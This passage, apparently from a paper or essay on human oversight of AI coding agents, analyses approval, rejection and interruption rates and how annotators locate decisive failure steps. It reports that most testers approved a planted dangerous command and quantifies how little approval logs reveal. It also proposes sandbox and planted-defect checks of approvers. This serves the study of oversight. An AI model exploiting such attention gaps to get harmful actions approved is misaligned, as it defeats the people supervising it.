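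A person with a software background labelled 30 of the failed runs and 10 successful ones without being told which had failed. They marked a mistake in 23 of the failures and only one of the successes, so they could usually tell from a complete log that something had gone wrong, but they were much less able to say where. Two of the 23 labels fell at the largest drop, 18 came later and 3 earlier. The researchers tested ten of the labels with rollouts, and the success rate did not fall at five of them. The study had only one human annotator, so it cannot show how much people differ.

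The largest drop typically came early, 28% of the way through the run, and in 35 of the 47 runs it came no later than the agent's first edit. The step often looked harmless. In one run, the agent's sixth step was a file search that led it to the wrong part of the program. Of the 32 rollouts from before the search, 9 succeeded, and none from after it did. A foresight approver would have seen an ordinary search command, and to forecast the failure would have had to predict how the agent would interpret the files it found.

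A step without a drop may still contain a mistake that the agent would recover from or that does not affect the result, like the false claim about averages in the mathematics example. Shen and colleagues' measurements therefore show only that the labels are poor estimates of advantage, not that the labelled steps were sound.

A run may also have no single decisive step. In 30 of the 47 runs, no single drop accounted for half of the total loss. When Shen and colleagues simulated their own procedure, it found the exact decisive step only 28% of the time. Human annotators also have trouble identifying this step. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), three annotators each spent between 23 and 31 hours labelling failures of multi-agent systems. They were uncertain about 15% to 30% of their labels and disagreed on some cases until they discussed them. *DoVer* (2025) re-examined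 these labels and marked some as uncertain. A log can contain several attempts with different strategies, so more than one step may be a defensible answer.

Published labels can hide such disagreement. For *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), three experienced annotators worked independently, then jointly reviewed every case that any of them had marked as uncertain until they all agreed. This probably produces better labels, but their final agreement does not show how often one person working alone, as an approver usually does, would have reached the same answer.

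### How often people approve, reject and interrupt

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission to take an action but reject 39% of the plans it presents. Anthropic published these figures to support replacing most permission requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that manual approval works badly.

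An approval rate of 97% could be correct if nearly all the requests are for routine commands. To see whether people were paying attention, Anthropic tested 1,053 paid testers in a prepared environment. Partway through the session, it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have cared less about damage than ordinary users. But recognizing a clearly dangerous command requires almost no forecasting, so most of these approvals must be failures of attention.

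People may reject plans more often than permission requests because they see fewer plans and can compare a plan directly with what they want. Anthropic's analysis of 400,000 sessions found that users make about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it. Another model classified these decisions from the transcripts. If people know more about their goals than about the agent's commands, approving plans will use their knowledge better than approving each command.

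Experienced users also supervise agents differently from new users. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports from Anthropic's data that new users let the agent run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. Interruptions also rise with experience, from about 5% of work steps to about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as experienced users letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong, which would be a move from foresight to hindsight. The data may also reflect which users stay long enough to become experienced.

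*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) is an independent record of almost 18,000 coding sessions from developers who agreed to publish their logs. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns, where a turn is everything the agent does after one prompt. In another 45.7%, they pushed back afterwards by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. Only 59% of the code that agents wrote ended up in the users' saved versions. These developers were early adopters, and a language model classified the pushback.

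Users reject 3% of permission requests and later object in 46% of turns, but these rates are not directly comparable because a turn contains many actions. If each of ten actions had an independent 3% chance of rejection, users would reject at least one action in 26% of turns ($1 - 0.97^{10}$). The remaining gap is consistent with people noticing problems more easily in finished work, but the two figures come from different users and measure different things.

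In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) recorded 20 people who each completed 20 tasks with a web agent and could take control at any time. Some hardly ever intervened. Others took over late and finished the task themselves, alternated with the agent throughout, or made short corrections and handed control back. An unchallenged step is therefore weaker evidence of approval when the user rarely intervenes than when the user often corrects the agent.

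People intervened to correct errors, to get past web pages the agent could not handle, and to enforce preferences. Some had not stated a preference, such as a brand of toothpaste, until they saw the agent act against it. The approver's forecast is incomplete here because they have not yet worked out what they want. Others stopped the agent before it made a mistake, particularly in tasks they had to repeat because of earlier errors. These users had learned something about the agent's policy and were using that knowledge to forecast.

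### How much a log of approvals can reveal

The approval rate limits how much a yes or no can tell anyone. If an approver says yes with probability $a$, the average information in a verdict is at most

$$-a\log_2 a - (1-a)\log_2(1-a)$$

bits, where one bit is the information in the toss of a fair coin.

| Approval rate | Most information per verdict |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 bits |
| 61% (plans in Claude Code) | 0.96 bits |
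| 90% | 0.47 bits |
| 97% (permission requests in Claude Code) | 0.19 bits |
| 99% | 0.08 bits |

At an approval rate of 97%, an approval carries about 0.04 bits and a rejection about 5 bits, so the rare rejections supply more than three quarters of the information. The average information per verdict is an upper limit on what a verdict can reveal about anything, and a verdict usually reveals much less about a particular question. Suppose one command in a hundred is dangerous, and a user rejects 3% of all commands but only 13.6% of the dangerous ones. Each verdict then gives an average of about 0.0016 bits about whether the command was dangerous, so it takes more than 600 verdicts to get about one bit.

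A log also cannot show whether the rejections were right, because a rejected step never runs. Suppose an approver accepts 90 of 100 proposed steps, each from a different task, and 72 of those 90 tasks succeed. The log is the same in all three cases below.

| Success rate the 10 rejected steps would have had | Success rate if all 100 had run | What the rejections did |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 74% | Removed mostly bad steps |
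| 80% | 80% | Selected no better than chance |
| 100% | 82% | Removed only good steps |

The results of tasks in which the approver rejected a step do not solve this problem, because they depend on what the agent did instead. Even the 72 successes may be partly due to the approver's later verdicts.

Training a model to predict approvals does not help either. Guo and colleagues trained models to predict when users would intervene, and users rated agents with these models as more useful. Such a model can reduce unnecessary interruptions, but it learns to predict when people step in, even if they do so too late or without a good reason.

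### Checking an approver's forecasts

To check a forecast, an approver has to state it as a probability before the step runs. It helps to ask for several forecasts at different distances. For the approver who expects the agent always to use its tests, when it really does so four times in five, the records after many tasks with a test would look like this:

| Event | Average forecast | Observed rate |
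|---|---|---|
| The agent uses the test | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| The fix works, given that the agent uses the test | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| The fix works | 0.90 | 0.80 |

The final forecast is too high by 0.1 because, as the first two rows show, the approver understands the code but not the agent. With 100 tasks, the standard error of an observed rate of 0.8 is 0.04, so this error would be visible. But twenty steps from the same task share one final result, so they do not count as twenty independent tests.

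*Calibration* means that events forecast with a probability of 0.8 happen 80% of the time. A calibrated approver may still be unable to tell good runs from bad ones. A common measure of both abilities is the average squared difference between the forecast and the result, counted as 1 or 0, where lower is better. An approver who says 0.8 after every test scores 0.16. One who can tell whether the agent will use the test, and correctly says 0.9 or 0.4, scores 0.12. The consistency test from the earlier section can reveal some errors sooner, but it cannot replace checking forecasts against results.

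The comparison can overstate the skill of a forecaster who knows only which tasks are hard. Suppose half of all tasks succeed 90% of the time and the other half 30% of the time. A forecaster who rates every easy task high and every hard task low will rank a random success above a random failure 81% of the time, counting ties as half, but will do no better than chance within a single task. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) raises this problem for programs that predict whether an agent will fail, and compares successful and failed runs of the same model on the same task. A check of human approvers could do the same by having the agent attempt each task several times.

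A designer can run a random sample of rejected steps in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the environment. Shen and colleagues' restart method shows how this could work. They started a fresh copy of the computer, repeated the recorded commands, and checked after each one that the output and the changed files matched the original run. The agent then continued from that point with new random choices. They rebuilt 70 of the 94 runs they tried this way. Most of the other 24 had printed values that differed each time.

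If the designer samples a fraction $q$ of the rejected steps, each sampled result stands for $1/q$ of them. The success rate that all $N$ proposed steps would have had is then approximately

$$\frac{1}{N}\Big[\sum_{\text{approved}} Y + \frac{1}{q}\sum_{\text{sampled rejections}} Y\Big],$$

where $Y$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure. To estimate an average across rejections, running 100 different steps once each is better than running ten steps ten times each, because steps differ. If 40% succeed, the standard error with 100 steps is 0.05. At an approval rate of 90%, it takes about 1,000 proposed steps to collect that many rejections, and at 97% it takes more than 3,300.

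An approver can be right to reject a step that succeeds in the sandbox, because its replacement may succeed more often. For example, if patching at once works 60% of the time, but after a refusal the agent writes a test and succeeds 80% of the time, the approver is right to refuse the patch. The designer therefore has to run both the rejected step and its replacement from the same state and compare their success rates. In both sets of runs, the later verdicts should come from the same approver, or from a model that closely imitates that approver, because the original forecast may have depended on those verdicts.

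The sandbox check covers good steps that the approver refused. To measure how often the approver accepts bad steps, a designer can plant known defects or dangerous requests, as both Anthropic and Dissanayake et al. did. Neither method works well for steps that depend on people outside the system. A sandbox can reproduce a database, but if the rejected step was an e-mail to a customer, the designer can only guess at the reply.
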